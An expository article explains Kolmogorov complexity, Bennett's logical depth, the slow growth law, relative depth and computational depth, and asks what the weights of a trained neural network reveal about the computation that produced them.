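# Logical depth and computational depth: what an object, or a trained neural network, reveals about the computation that made it

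## What does it mean for an object to carry evidence of its history?

Logical depth is a measure of complexity that the physicist Charles Bennett of IBM Research developed in the 1980s. It is the time a computer needs to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible one. Computational depth, a later measure, expresses a similar property in bits of description instead of time. Both belong to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s.

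Bennett wanted to define what increases when matter organizes itself, as it did when life arose on Earth. His definition covers any object that can be written as a string of bits, including a trained neural network, which is a file of numbers. Producing that file can take months on thousands of processors. No published work settles how much of this computation the file gives evidence of.

Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* compares three kinds of long string. A string of zeros is so regular that a tiny program with a loop prints it almost at once. A record of coin tosses has no regularity, so a program that prints it has to contain the whole record, but that program also finishes quickly because it only copies. The second million digits of pi look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program can produce them by computing pi, discarding the first million digits and printing the next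 million. This program has to do a lot of computation before it prints anything. Someone who found the digits would therefore have some reason to infer that a computation produced them, which is not true of the zeros or the coin tosses.

Bennett himself cautioned that nobody has proved the digits of pi are deep, because some equally short program might produce them faster. Computing them also takes only modest work, since known methods produce millions of digits in seconds on an ordinary computer.

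An object can carry strong evidence of its history even when that history was short. When a hammer shatters a piece of glass, the fragments fit together in atomic detail, which is excellent evidence that they were once joined, but the event took an instant. A fossil is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution. Old rocks fall in between, because their isotope ratios show how long ago they solidified, but a computer could simulate the aging quickly. Bennett therefore counts their history as long in time but short in computation.

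### Programs and shortest descriptions

Here, a program is a finite string of bits that a computer runs. A universal machine is a computer that can simulate any other computer, given a suitable program. Any general-purpose programming language with unlimited memory qualifies. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. The usual definition also requires that no program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can detect where a program ends.

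Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, work through the standard cases. A string of 10,000 ones has a very short program, which needs only a fixed loop instruction and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The program for the first n bits of pi is nearly as short. A fixed program computes them given n, so K, the length of the shortest program, grows only like the logarithm of n. For n coin tosses, K is almost always about n.

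This definition does not include running time. K is therefore similar for the digits of pi and the string of zeros, and it is highest for sequences of coin tosses, which are not organized. K measures randomness, so a measure of the work that went into making an object must also include running time.

The choice of machine changes K(x) by at most a constant. A program in one language can be turned into a program in another by putting a compiler in front of it, and the compiler's length does not depend on x. In the discussion printed after Bennett's paper, a physicist asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call such a machine simple, and that even on this machine complexities would shift by no more than the information content of the genome. The constant makes K nearly meaningless for short strings.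 Bennett estimates that strings should be longer than a few thousand bits, and the weights of a large neural network are millions of times longer than that.

The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine receives y as an extra input. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the example of sending x to a friend, who needs a shorter message if she already has a similar string y. Grünwald and Vitányi give an example where the reduction is almost total. They take a random number x of n bits and let y be three times x. The complexity of y alone is about n, but given x it is only a small constant, enough to encode the instruction "multiply by three".

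### Most strings have no short description

Every string of n fair coin tosses has the same probability, 2^-n, including the string of n zeros. Yet anyone shown a thousand zeros would refuse to believe they came from a fair coin. Classical probability theory does not clearly explain why, as Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) point out in *Algorithmic statistics*. The algorithmic explanation is that a plausible result of coin tossing should be incompressible, meaning it has no description much shorter than itself.

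A counting argument shows why this answer works. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits. A program that saves more than 3 bits on one of them must be shorter than 7 bits, and only 127 bit strings are that short (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 64). Each program has at most one output, so at most 127 of the 1,024 strings, fewer than one in eight, can have such a program. On a real machine, the fixed overhead would outweigh any savings on strings this short, but the same count works at any length. There are 2^n strings of length n and fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so the fraction of strings with K(x) < n − k is below 2^−k.

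The bound does not depend on the string's length, n. Fewer than 1% of strings can be compressed by more than 7 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. A file that shrinks by a few thousand bits therefore almost certainly did not come from coin tosses, and some regularity in its origin needs explaining.

No program can find the shortest description of every string, because no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a short program could search for the first string whose complexity is at least m and print it. That program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number m, which takes roughly 2 log m bits to write so that the machine can tell where it ends. For large m, the whole program is much shorter than m bits, so the string would have a description shorter than its complexity, which is a contradiction.

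K can still be approximated from above. Any compression program, such as gzip, gives an upper bound once the length of the decompressor is added. A longer search may lower the bound, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached K. Shen points out that a string produced by a million coin tosses has complexity above 100,000 with overwhelming probability, but by his rough estimate neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove this of the particular string. A short program is enough to prove that a string is compressible, but failing to find one proves little. Bennett concludes that at any time some phenomena will look more random and less deep to science than they are.

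### The shortest program as an explanation

To connect K to an object's history, Bennett treats the programs that output x as rival hypotheses about how x came about. In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (2019), he imagines a monkey typing zeros and ones at random into a universal machine. The chance that the monkey types a particular program of length l is 2^-l, so a program ten bits longer than another is about a thousand times less likely. Adding up the chances of all programs that output x gives the algorithmic probability of x, which equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor. Short programs supply most of that sum, so if the machine outputs x, the best guess is that the monkey typed a short program.

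The same idea lets us measure in bits how ad hoc an explanation is. A shortest program for x is nearly incompressible, since any much shorter description of the program would also be a shorter description of x. A program that can be compressed by s bits contains s bits of redundancy. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* treats this redundancy as s bits of ad hoc assumptions. A program that prints a million zeros by spelling out every zero is an extreme case, with nearly a million bits of unnecessary detail.

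Bennett explicitly assumes that the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation. Under that assumption, the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Philosophers have disputed whether algorithmic information theory can justify the assumption. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs the argument that it can and concludes that the argument fails to justify it. The paper argues that the supposed preference for simplicity is an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that the patterns worth expecting are computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) examines how the predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that different choices lead to the same predictions as data accumulate, but the paper argues that computable approximations, the only kind anyone could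 use, lose the universal guarantee.

An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a simple reason to expect trouble of this kind. Given any computable method for predicting the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it. So every rule of inference that a person or machine can carry out fails to learn some computable patterns.

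Grünwald and Vitányi defend the weaker claim that preferring short hypotheses is an effective strategy for learning from limited data, even when the truth has no short description. That defense seems sound for prediction, but it helps less with history, where the goal is to find out what happened.

The theorems about depth concern how long short programs run, and they hold whether or not we treat programs as explanations. But we do have to treat programs as explanations to infer, from the fact that every short program for an object is slow, that the object probably took a long computation to make.

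Bennett describes a case in which the inference misses a long history. He considers a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a simple rule updates repeatedly, and lets it run for an enormous time after it has settled into disorder. To reproduce the final state by retracing its true history, a program must contain the exact number of steps, which typically takes about n bits to write down for a state of n bits. That program is no shorter than one that prints the state directly, so the true history loses its advantage as an explanation. The inference can also err in the other direction, because a structure that appears to have had a long past may be a freak thermal fluctuation.

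### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

Training starts from initial weights, which are usually random. The randomness comes from a generator that is itself a deterministic program, and a single number, the seed, fixes everything the generator produces. The seed often fixes the order of the training data as well. At each step the computer takes a small batch of data and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves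 the weights a little that way. In the simplest version the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t),

where w(t) stands for all the weights at step t, g(t) is the gradient (the rate at which the loss on that batch changes with each weight) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Most training runs use a more elaborate rule, the optimizer, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. After many thousands of such steps, the final weights are what the developer keeps and uses.

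Developers usually save more than the final weights during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, often with the optimizer's running averages. A training log is any record of the run, such as the data order, seeds, settings, losses and checkpoints. People who download a finished network commonly get the final weights and little or none of this.

The training code, data, seed and settings together form a program whose output is the network's final weights, provided that the hardware does the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. A billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits. Given the data, the code, seed and settings are enough to reproduce the weights, and even with 100 megabytes of supporting software they take up about 0.8 billion bits, a twentieth of the size. This length is an upper bound on the conditional complexity of the weights given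 the data, so the weights are highly compressible once the data are known. The bound doesn't show whether this description is close to the shortest, or whether another of similar length would run faster.

We can ask two questions about any such file of weights. How much computation does it give evidence of, and how hard is it to recover that computation from the weights, including the data, the seed and the path of the updates? Answering one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a cryptographically secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a page of random-looking digits in a fraction of a second. The page therefore gives evidence of hardly any computation, yet nobody knows a practical way to recover the seed from it.

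## How does logical depth measure the work behind an object?

An ephemeris is a table that gives the positions of the moon and the planets for every day of a period such as a century. It holds no more information than the equations of motion and the initial conditions used to calculate it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. People still want the table because it saves them the calculation. Bennett used this example in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*, the 1988 chapter where he developed his definition. Vereshchagin and Shen reproduce the passage. He argued that the value of such a message lies in its "buried redundancy", the parts that a reader could have worked out alone, but only with a lot of time or computation.

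According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), the idea of logical depth first appeared in print before Bennett's 1988 chapter, in someone else's paper, with Bennett's permission and a reference to an undated manuscript of his. Defining it took several attempts, which the 1988 chapter presents in order.

### From the shortest program to all programs

The simplest candidate for the depth of x is the running time of its shortest program, which Bennett treats as the most plausible explanation of x. This measure is unreliable because a slightly longer program may run far faster. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 5,000 bits and runs for a century, while a program of 5,003 bits produces the same string in a second. Random typing is only eight times less likely to produce the longer program, which is weak evidence against a quick origin. Moving to another machine could also change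 program lengths by a few bits and make the fast program the shortest, which would cut the depth of the same string from a century to a second.

Bennett's next candidate therefore allows a margin of s bits. The depth of x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most K(x) + s bits long. In the example, the depth is a century for s = 0, 1 or 2, and a second for s = 3 or more. Depth is now a function of s, and it never rises as s grows, because a wider margin admits more programs. Changing the machine shifts s by at most a constant.

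One more bit of margin can greatly reduce an object's depth. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) proves that, for a sequence of ever longer strings, one extra bit at the right level for each string turns a depth that no computer could calculate into one that a computer can. A rough count suggests why such jumps must happen. No computable function of a string's length limits how long its shortest program may run. If one did, a computer could run every short program up to that limit and find K(x), which is impossible. But a program that prints an n-bit string verbatim needs only about n log n steps and a margin of little more than n bits. Raising s to that margin takes about n one-bit increases, so at least one of them must cause a huge drop in depth. Anyone who calls an object deep therefore has to state the significance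 level too.

Bennett had a different objection to this candidate, which is that it considers only the length of each program that outputs x and ignores how many there are. The monkey is as likely to type one of 2^k different programs of n + k bits as one particular program of n bits. If all of those longer programs output x, together they should count as much as a single n-bit program that does.

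He therefore turned to the algorithmic probability of x, written P(x). Let P_t(x) be the part of it that comes from programs that finish within t steps. As t grows, P_t(x) rises toward P(x). The depth of x at significance level s is now the least t for which

P_t(x) / P(x) ≥ 2^-s.

Bennett compares this to an ordinary statistical test. If a string is deep at 20 bits of significance, fewer than one in a million of the monkey's successful computations finish within the time limit. We can then reject the hypothesis that the string originated within that limit as confidently as we would reject the claim that a fair coin produced 20 tails in a row.

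### The final definition and its common substitute

Bennett's final definition returns to single programs but tests them differently. A program p is itself a string of bits, so it has its own complexity K(p), and |p| − K(p) is the number of bits by which it is compressible (|p| is its length). The depth of x at significance level s is

D_s(x) = the least running time of any program p that outputs x and satisfies |p| − K(p) < s.

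A string is t-deep at significance s if its depth at that significance exceeds t, so every program that produces it within t steps contains at least s bits of redundancy, which the previous section called ad hoc assumptions. Bennett thought the probability version captured the informal idea well enough, but he chose the final version because it seemed to give a stronger form of the slow growth law, the theorem that fast processes rarely create depth.

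The probability version and the final version almost agree. Suppose every fast program for x is compressible by at least s bits. Replacing each one with its compressed form makes it at least 2^s times more likely to be typed at random. The compressed programs also lead to x, so their total probability is at most a constant times P(x). The original fast programs therefore account for at most about a 2^-s fraction of P(x). The converse holds to within a few bits. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove that the two versions give the same depth at levels that differ by at most K(s) plus a constant, which is not much more than the number of bits needed to write s down.

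Many later papers use neither of these versions and return to the margin above K(x). For example, *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler variant, the time needed by "a program no more than c bits longer than a shortest program". This makes it easier for an object to count as deep. Any program whose length is within s bits of K(x) is also incompressible to within about s bits, for the same reason that a shortest program is nearly incompressible. But an incompressible program can also be long and fast. Such a program makes x shallow under Bennett's final definition, while the definition based on the margin excludes it because of its length.

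A procedure might use 1,000 coin tosses and quickly produce the same string x for half of all possible toss sequences. A program made of the procedure and one successful sequence is 1,000 bits longer than the procedure alone. The shortest program for x may avoid storing a sequence by trying all 2^1000 possibilities, which makes it hopelessly slow. If there is no other fast program, x is deep at 900 bits of significance by the rule that compares a program's length with K(x). It is shallow by the final definition, because most of the successful sequences are incompressible. The final definition seems right here, since half of all toss sequences lead to x and explaining it therefore requires no unlikely assumption.

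Nobody has proved that strings like this exist. When a physicist asked Bennett why he counted all programs and not only the shortest, Bennett mentioned possible objects that are "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow", meaning that they have a high fast probability but no single short, fast program. According to Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, whether a high fast probability always comes with a short, fast program is a major open problem. The choice of definition matters little for results that measure running time on an extremely coarse scale, as those in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* do, but it matters more for telling whether an object took a day or a year to compute.

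### Why a verbatim copy limits the evidence

Every string x can be produced quickly by a program that contains x verbatim and prints it. The program's length is |x| plus a term of order log |x| for marking where the string ends. Because the program can be rebuilt from x, it compresses to about K(x) bits, so it contains about |x| − K(x) bits of redundancy. At any significance level above that, the program counts as an acceptable explanation of x, and the depth of x is only the time needed to print it.

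An object can therefore be deep only at significance levels up to roughly its length minus its complexity, K(x). A file of ten million bits with a complexity of nine million can be deep at significance levels up to about a million bits. If the complexity of a file that long is only 50 bits less than its length, the limit is about 50 bits, plus the logarithmic overhead. A typical string of coin tosses is shallow because its complexity is about equal to its length.

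The limit applies to the strength of the evidence, not the length of the history. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett compares this to a microscopic fossil, which can be good evidence for an arbitrarily long evolution. A string of n bits could be the output of a program that runs for longer than any computable function of n. The only general upper bound is the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest running time of any halting program up to a given length. It grows faster than every computable function, so the bound is of no practical use.

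### Shallow strings, deep strings and two ways to store the same answers

Zeros are shallow under this definition because the loop that prints them is short and fast. For the first million bits of pi, the print program is hardly a restriction, since almost all of the bits are redundant and the possible significance is correspondingly large. But as the previous section noted, nobody has proved that every faster program is compressible.

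Mathematicians can prove that the halting set, the standard example of a problem that no program solves, is deep. The set can be written as a sequence of bits, one for each program in a numbered list, with a 1 if the program eventually halts and a 0 if it runs forever. The first million bits contain little information. Someone who knows only how many of the first million programs halt, a number of at most 20 bits, can run them all side by side until that many have stopped. The rest never halt, so their bits are all 0. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz use this argument in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* to show that the first n bits have a complexity of only about log n.

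However, no computable function of n bounds the time the last program takes to halt. Bennett proved that a much faster method would not suffice. He calls an infinite sequence strongly deep if, for every computable function t and every significance level, all but finitely many of its prefixes have depth greater than t(n), where n is the length of the prefix. The halting sequence is strongly deep, but computable sequences and random sequences are not.

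Chaitin's Omega contains the same answers in a far more compact form. Omega is the probability that the monkey's program halts, written in binary. Given its first n bits, we can decide which programs of at most n bits halt. We run all programs side by side, and each time a program of length l halts, we add 2^-l to a running total. We stop when the total reaches the number given by the first n bits of Omega. Any program of at most n bits that is still running then will never halt, because it would add at least 2^-n and push the total above Omega.

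Thirty bits of Omega can thus replace a halting table with about a billion entries. But Omega's digits are incompressible, so a program that prints them verbatim is close to the shortest possible. That program runs quickly, which makes Omega shallow. Omega contains the information needed to solve the halting problem, but getting any answer from it requires doing the whole computation, while the halting table lists the answer directly.

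A computer with access to the halting sequence can solve every decidable problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Access to a random sequence lets it solve in polynomial time only the decidable problems it could already solve that fast by tossing coins. Juedes and colleagues formalized this difference in usefulness. They call a sequence weakly useful if access to it lets a computer solve more than a negligible share of all decidable problems within one computable time limit, and they prove that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. The theorem does not include the converse, so depth alone does not guarantee that a sequence is useful.

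Bennett used a diagonal construction, which picks a string that differs from everything on a list, to prove that deep finite strings exist. Given a length n and a time limit T, the procedure runs every program for T steps, calculates P_T(x) for every n-bit string x, and prints the first string for which this probability is at most 2^-n. Such a string must exist because the probabilities of the 2^n strings add up to at most 1. Quick programs rarely produce this string, but the procedure, n and T together give a short description of it. Its total probability P(x) is therefore at least about 2^-K(T), apart from a factor that depends on log n. Comparing the two probabilities shows that the string is T-deep at a significance of n − K(T) − O(log n) bits, where O(log n) is a term that grows like the logarithm of n.

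With n = 100,000 and T = 2^100,000, T is easy to describe, so most of the 100,000 bits remain as significance. A program that halts within T steps can read up to T bits, so the procedure has to run about 2^T programs and takes more than 2^T steps to make a string that is certain to be T-deep. Bennett calls such a computation "utterly nonphysical". *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) adds that the significance depends on K(T), which nobody can compute in general, and that the significance can vary greatly from one time limit to another.

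### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure of organized complexity that could not rise quickly. A flask of sterile nutrient solution does not become a bacterial culture within a day, although the second law of thermodynamics permits the change. It does if someone adds a single bacterium. Bennett argues that this first bacterium already contains nearly all of the culture's organized complexity. The slow growth law is a similar result for logical depth.

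The law concerns a random program q that takes a string x as its input. Choose any significance level s and any number of additional bits k. The output of q is excessively deep if its depth at the higher level s + k exceeds the sum of three times:

- the depth of x at level s,
- the running time of q,
- a constant that depends only on the machine.

The probability that coin tossing produces a program with an excessively deep output is less than 2^(−k + c), where c is another constant of the machine. If k is 40 bits larger than c, the probability is less than one in a trillion.

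The proof joins two programs into one. Let p be the program that determines the depth of x, which outputs x in exactly that time and is compressible by fewer than s bits. Let q be a program that turns x into an excessively deep output. The joined program runs p and then applies q to x, finishing within the sum of the three times. By the definition of depth, a program can produce so deep an output that quickly only if it is compressible by at least s + k bits. The joined program's algorithmic probability is therefore at least 2^(s+k) times the value implied by its length alone.

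Up to a constant factor, the sum of these probabilities over all programs q with excessively deep outputs is at least 2^(s + k − |p|) times the probability that coin tossing produces such a q. Anyone who has one of the joined programs can easily recover p by running it until p has finished. The algorithmic probability of p is therefore at least as large as this sum, up to a constant factor. Since p is compressible by fewer than s bits, its algorithmic probability is at most about 2^(s − |p|). Together, these bounds imply that the probability of getting a q with an excessively deep output is below about 2^-k.

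The theorem also limits deterministic processes. Coin tossing produces one particular program of l bits with probability 2^-l. If that program has an excessively deep output, 2^-l must be smaller than the bound, so l must be larger than k − c. A fast program of 1,000 bits can therefore create excess depth only where k is below roughly 1,000 bits. The same limit applies to a program that prints a deep string from a stored copy. It can be fast only because it is long, and coin tossing would almost never produce it.

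*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a proof for infinite sequences that takes only a few lines. It uses weightings, which assign every string a nonnegative number, with a total of at most 1. Algorithmic probability P is a weighting that a computer can approximate from below, and up to a constant factor it is at least as large as any other weighting of that kind. A sequence is strongly deep exactly when, for every computable weighting w, P(x)/w(x) grows without limit as x runs through longer and longer beginnings of the sequence.

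Let F be a transformation of strings that always finishes within a computable time limit, and assume that each output comes from a finite set of inputs that a computer can list. Given a computable weighting w on the inputs, let v(y) be the total weight of all inputs that F turns into y. This v is a computable weighting on the outputs. Bienvenu and Porter then define

m(x) = w(x) · P(F(x)) / v(F(x)).

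Summed over all inputs that lead to the same y, this gives P(y), so the total of m is at most 1. A computer can also approximate m from below, which means that m(x) is at most a constant times P(x). Dividing both sides by w(x) gives

P(F(x)) / v(F(x)) ≤ constant · P(x) / w(x).

If the output sequence is strongly deep, the left side grows without limit. The right side must then also grow without limit for every w, so the input sequence was already strongly deep.

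The same paper shows that even with unlimited time, a computer with an endless supply of coin tosses has probability zero of producing a strongly deep sequence. But it has a positive probability of producing a sequence that is deep with respect to a single fixed time limit. A strongly deep sequence must be deep with respect to every computable time limit at once, a standard that no physical object has to meet.

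### Depth relative to another object

An object may take a long time to make from nothing but only a moment to make from something else. Bennett therefore also defines depth relative to an object x that is available for free. The depth of y relative to x, at significance level s, is the least running time of any program p that turns x into y and satisfies

|p| − K(p given x) < s.

A program also counts as redundant if it repeats material already in x, even if it would be incompressible on its own. The halting table remains deep relative to Omega. Omega contains all the information in the table, but extracting it still takes the long computation.

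Relative depth behaves in unexpected ways. Bennett's main example uses exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The exclusive-or of 0110 and 0011 is 0101, and combining 0101 with 0110 gives back 0011. Let d be a deep string with a short description, r a string of coin tosses of the same length, and y their exclusive-or. Since r is random, y is equally likely to be any string of that length. Both r and y are therefore almost certainly incompressible, and both are shallow.

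Relative to r, however, y is deep. Suppose a fast program without much redundancy could turn r into y. We could then add r to the program, compute y, and combine the two to obtain d quickly. Nothing in the resulting program would be very redundant, so d would not have been deep. Copying y verbatim does not help, because once r is available, a short program can produce y by slowly computing d and combining it with r, which makes almost all of the copy redundant.

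Relative shallowness is therefore not transitive. A string of zeros is shallow relative to r, because a simple loop can print the zeros without using r. The string y is shallow relative to the zeros, because a program can print y verbatim and the zeros do not make any part of that copy redundant. Yet y is deep relative to r. The two quick steps do not combine into a quick explanation of how y came from r, because the first step discards r. Assuming a verbatim copy of y is reasonable for someone who has only the zeros, but not for someone who still has r, because r makes part of the copy redundant.

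Together, the two shallow strings also form a deep object, since anyone who has both can quickly recover d. Bennett points out that a deep object can thus arise quickly when two suitably correlated shallow ones are brought together. This is compatible with the slow growth law because r and y were not independent. Whoever made y from r already had d. Neither string alone contains any trace of the computation that produced d.

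These definitions leave open whether anyone could find the short program from the finished object alone. Bennett calls an object cryptic if that search is hard, a property separate from logical depth.

### What nobody can prove or compute

The depth of a deep object can be proved, but the proof takes a lot of computation. Suppose someone has a short program for x and wants to show that x is t-deep. They can run all programs for t steps and add up the probabilities of those that output x, which gives P_t(x) exactly. The short program gives a lower limit for P(x), and comparing this limit with P_t(x) shows how significant the depth is. But there are about 2^t programs to run, so the computation grows exponentially with t and is far beyond any computer for even a few hundred steps. If nobody has found the short program yet, there is also no computable limit on how long the search may take.

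Shallowness is harder to prove than depth. To show that x is shallow, someone would have to present a fast program for x and prove that the program can't be compressed by s bits. For a long program, such a proof is generally impossible with any amount of computation, just as it is for a long string of coin tosses.

One exception follows from the definition. A 100-bit program cannot contain 100 bits of redundancy, because even its shortest description needs at least one bit. Anyone with a fast 100-bit program for x has therefore proved that x is shallow at significance levels of 100 bits and above. For a string of a million zeros, that is proof enough for practical purposes. If an object's shortest known fast program has a billion bits, the same argument proves shallowness only at significance levels of a billion bits and above.

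Bennett regards these limits as less serious when the cause of an object is known. If a computer can simulate a process in time t, the slow growth law implies that the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t, and no one has to examine the result. This works for a physical system with known equations and starting conditions, and for a training run of known length, but it gives only an upper bound on depth. A lower bound is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that no equally simple cause could have produced the same effect faster.

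The difficulty is connected to an open question in the theory of computation. A machine with N bits of memory can be in 2^N different states, so it could run for about 2^N steps without repeating itself. Even so, the result might not be very deep, because every long computation in a small memory might have a shortcut that takes only polynomial time. Computer scientists call this possibility P = PSPACE. Most of them think it is false, but nobody has proved that. Until someone does, no one can point to a system that provably generates more depth than a polynomial in the amount of memory it uses.

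Cryptographers generally believe a stronger assumption, that there are pseudorandom generators whose output no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Bennett argues that if such generators exist, machines with limited memory can produce exponentially deep objects in time polynomial in the depth, and some physical processes do so too. Constructing the diagonal string requires no such assumption, but takes more than 2^T steps to guarantee depth T.

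Even a proven depth is only accurate up to a change of machine. One universal machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate what another does in t, so depths on different machines can differ by a polynomial, which is much more than the additive constant that separates Kolmogorov complexities. Depth also depends on whether the machine works in parallel. After Bennett's lecture, a physicist asked whether a beer-can pull-tab was as complex as the civilization that produced it. Bennett answered that this depends on how much of the world's history the pull-tab plausibly required, and also on the machine. A parallel machine can simulate all the other plausible byproducts of a beer-drinking civilization without taking any longer, so they add nothing to the civilization's depth. A serial machine has to compute them one after another, so the difference in depth between the civilization and its pull-tab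 may be larger.

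## What does computational depth measure, and what came after it?

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues introduced computational depth in *Computational Depth* (2006) to capture the intuition behind Bennett's logical depth with a simpler formula. Computational depth is a number of bits at a fixed running time, whereas logical depth is a running time at a fixed allowance of redundant bits.

The formula uses time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within the time limit t. The computational depth of x at that limit is

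K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of bits of description that unlimited time saves. The limit is usually a function of the string's length n, such as n² or 2^n.

Both terms are small for a string of zeros and about n for a string of n coin tosses, so the difference is close to zero in both cases. It is large only when x has short programs and all of them are slow.

As with logical depth, someone who has a short program for x can prove a lower bound, though this takes an exponentially long computation. If K^t(x) is 10,000 bits and someone finds a slow program of 2,000 bits, the depth is at least 8,000 bits, and finding a shorter program would only raise this bound.

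### Bits at a fixed time, time at a fixed number of bits

Suppose x is a million bits long and these are its best programs, in the sense that every other program for x is at least as long and as slow as one of them:

| Program length | Running time |
|---|---|
| 5,000 bits | 10^18 steps |
| 5,040 bits | 10^12 steps |
| 60,000 bits | 10^9 steps |
| 1,000,040 bits (verbatim copy) | 10^7 steps |

For logical depth, in the version that allows a margin of s bits above K(x), we choose a margin and look up the time, which is 10^18 steps for 20 bits and 10^12 steps for 100 bits. Computational depth is a number of bits that depends on the time limit we choose. It is 55,000 bits at a limit of 10^9 steps, 40 bits at 10^12 steps, and zero at 10^18 steps.

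The two measures describe the same trade-off. The logical depth of x with margin s exceeds t exactly when K^t(x) − K(x) exceeds s. Computational depth is more convenient for testing a particular time limit. In the example, the 40 bits are evidence against the hypothesis that x took only 10^12 steps, at odds of about a trillion to one.

Computational depth can change as abruptly as logical depth. Raising the time limit from just under 10^12 steps to 10^12 cuts the computational depth from 55,000 bits to 40.

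This exact correspondence does not extend to Bennett's final definition, which tests whether a program is compressible, not how far its length exceeds K(x). The previous section's hypothetical string, which a fast procedure produces from half of all sequences of 1,000 coin tosses, is shallow by that definition, but its computational depth would be about 1,000 bits.

### How many strings are deep?

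Bennett's diagonal construction produces one deep string for each length and time limit. Antunes and colleagues prove that there are exponentially many. For any ε between 0 and 1 and all large enough n, at least 2^(εn) strings of length n have a computational depth of at least

(1 − ε)n − c log n

at the time limit 2^n, where c is a constant.

The proof is a counting argument. Fewer than 2^(n−1) programs have n − 2 bits or fewer, so more than half of all n-bit strings have no program that short that finishes within 2^n steps. We list these strings in alphabetical order and keep the first 2^(εn). Each has a K^t of at least n − 1. But a slow program can rebuild the list and pick out a string by its position, which takes only εn bits, plus a term of order log n to specify n. Subtracting the second length from the first gives the theorem.

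With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this gives 2^1000 strings with a depth of roughly 9,000 bits each. That is only about one string in 2^9000, but it is nearly as many as can exist. A program that prints x verbatim keeps K^t(x) below n + O(log n), so a string of depth d has a complexity K(x) of at most n − d + O(log n), and at most 2^(n − d + O(log n)) strings have complexity that low.

### Depth and average running time

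An algorithm may be very slow on some inputs and still be fast on average, if the slow inputs are rare enough. How rare they are depends on the probability distribution of the inputs. Antunes and colleagues use the distribution that gives each string x the weight

m^t(x) = 2^(−K^t(x)),

which favors strings that have short, fast programs. They adopt a definition by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, under which a running time T is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0, the sum of m^t(x) · T(x)^ε / |x| over all x is finite. The exponent ε ensures that squaring or cubing a running time does not change the verdict.

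Their theorem is that T is polynomial on average under m^t exactly when

T(x) ≤ 2^(O(depth of x + log |x|)),

where the depth is K^t(x) − K(x). An algorithm that is fast on average can thus afford time exponential in an input's depth, and only on deep inputs can it be slow.

One direction follows from Kraft's inequality. Because no program is the beginning of another, a monkey typing random bits can never type two programs at once. The chances of typing each program, 2^(−length), therefore add up to at most 1, and so does the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x. Now let the running time be T(x) = 2^(K^t(x) − K(x)). Its average under m^t is the sum of

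2^(K^t(x) − K(x)) · 2^(−K^t(x)) = 2^(−K(x)),

which is at most 1. An input of depth d can take 2^d steps because its weight is 2^d times smaller than 2^(−K(x)). Dividing by |x| makes the sum smaller still, and the constants hidden in the O only raise T to a fixed power or multiply it by a polynomial.

For the other direction, take all inputs of length n that have K^t(x) = j and a running time of about 2^i. If this group has about 2^r members, a slow program can specify any one by its position, so K(x) is at most r + O(log n). The group contributes about 2^(r + εi − j) to the sum, up to a polynomial factor. Since the sum is finite, εi is at most about j − r, which is at most the depth of x plus O(log n).

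The same calculation shows that all strings of depth d or more have a combined weight of at most 2^−d under m^t. Antunes and colleagues also show that if a program can calculate a distribution's cumulative probabilities fast enough, the distribution gives each string a probability of at most a constant times that string's weight under m^t. A string drawn from such a distribution therefore has depth d or more with a probability of at most a constant times 2^−d.

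Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had already proved that when inputs are weighted by 2^(−K(x)), an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time. Their result is the limiting case, because as t grows, K^t(x) approaches K(x), the depth goes to zero, and only a polynomial running time is left.

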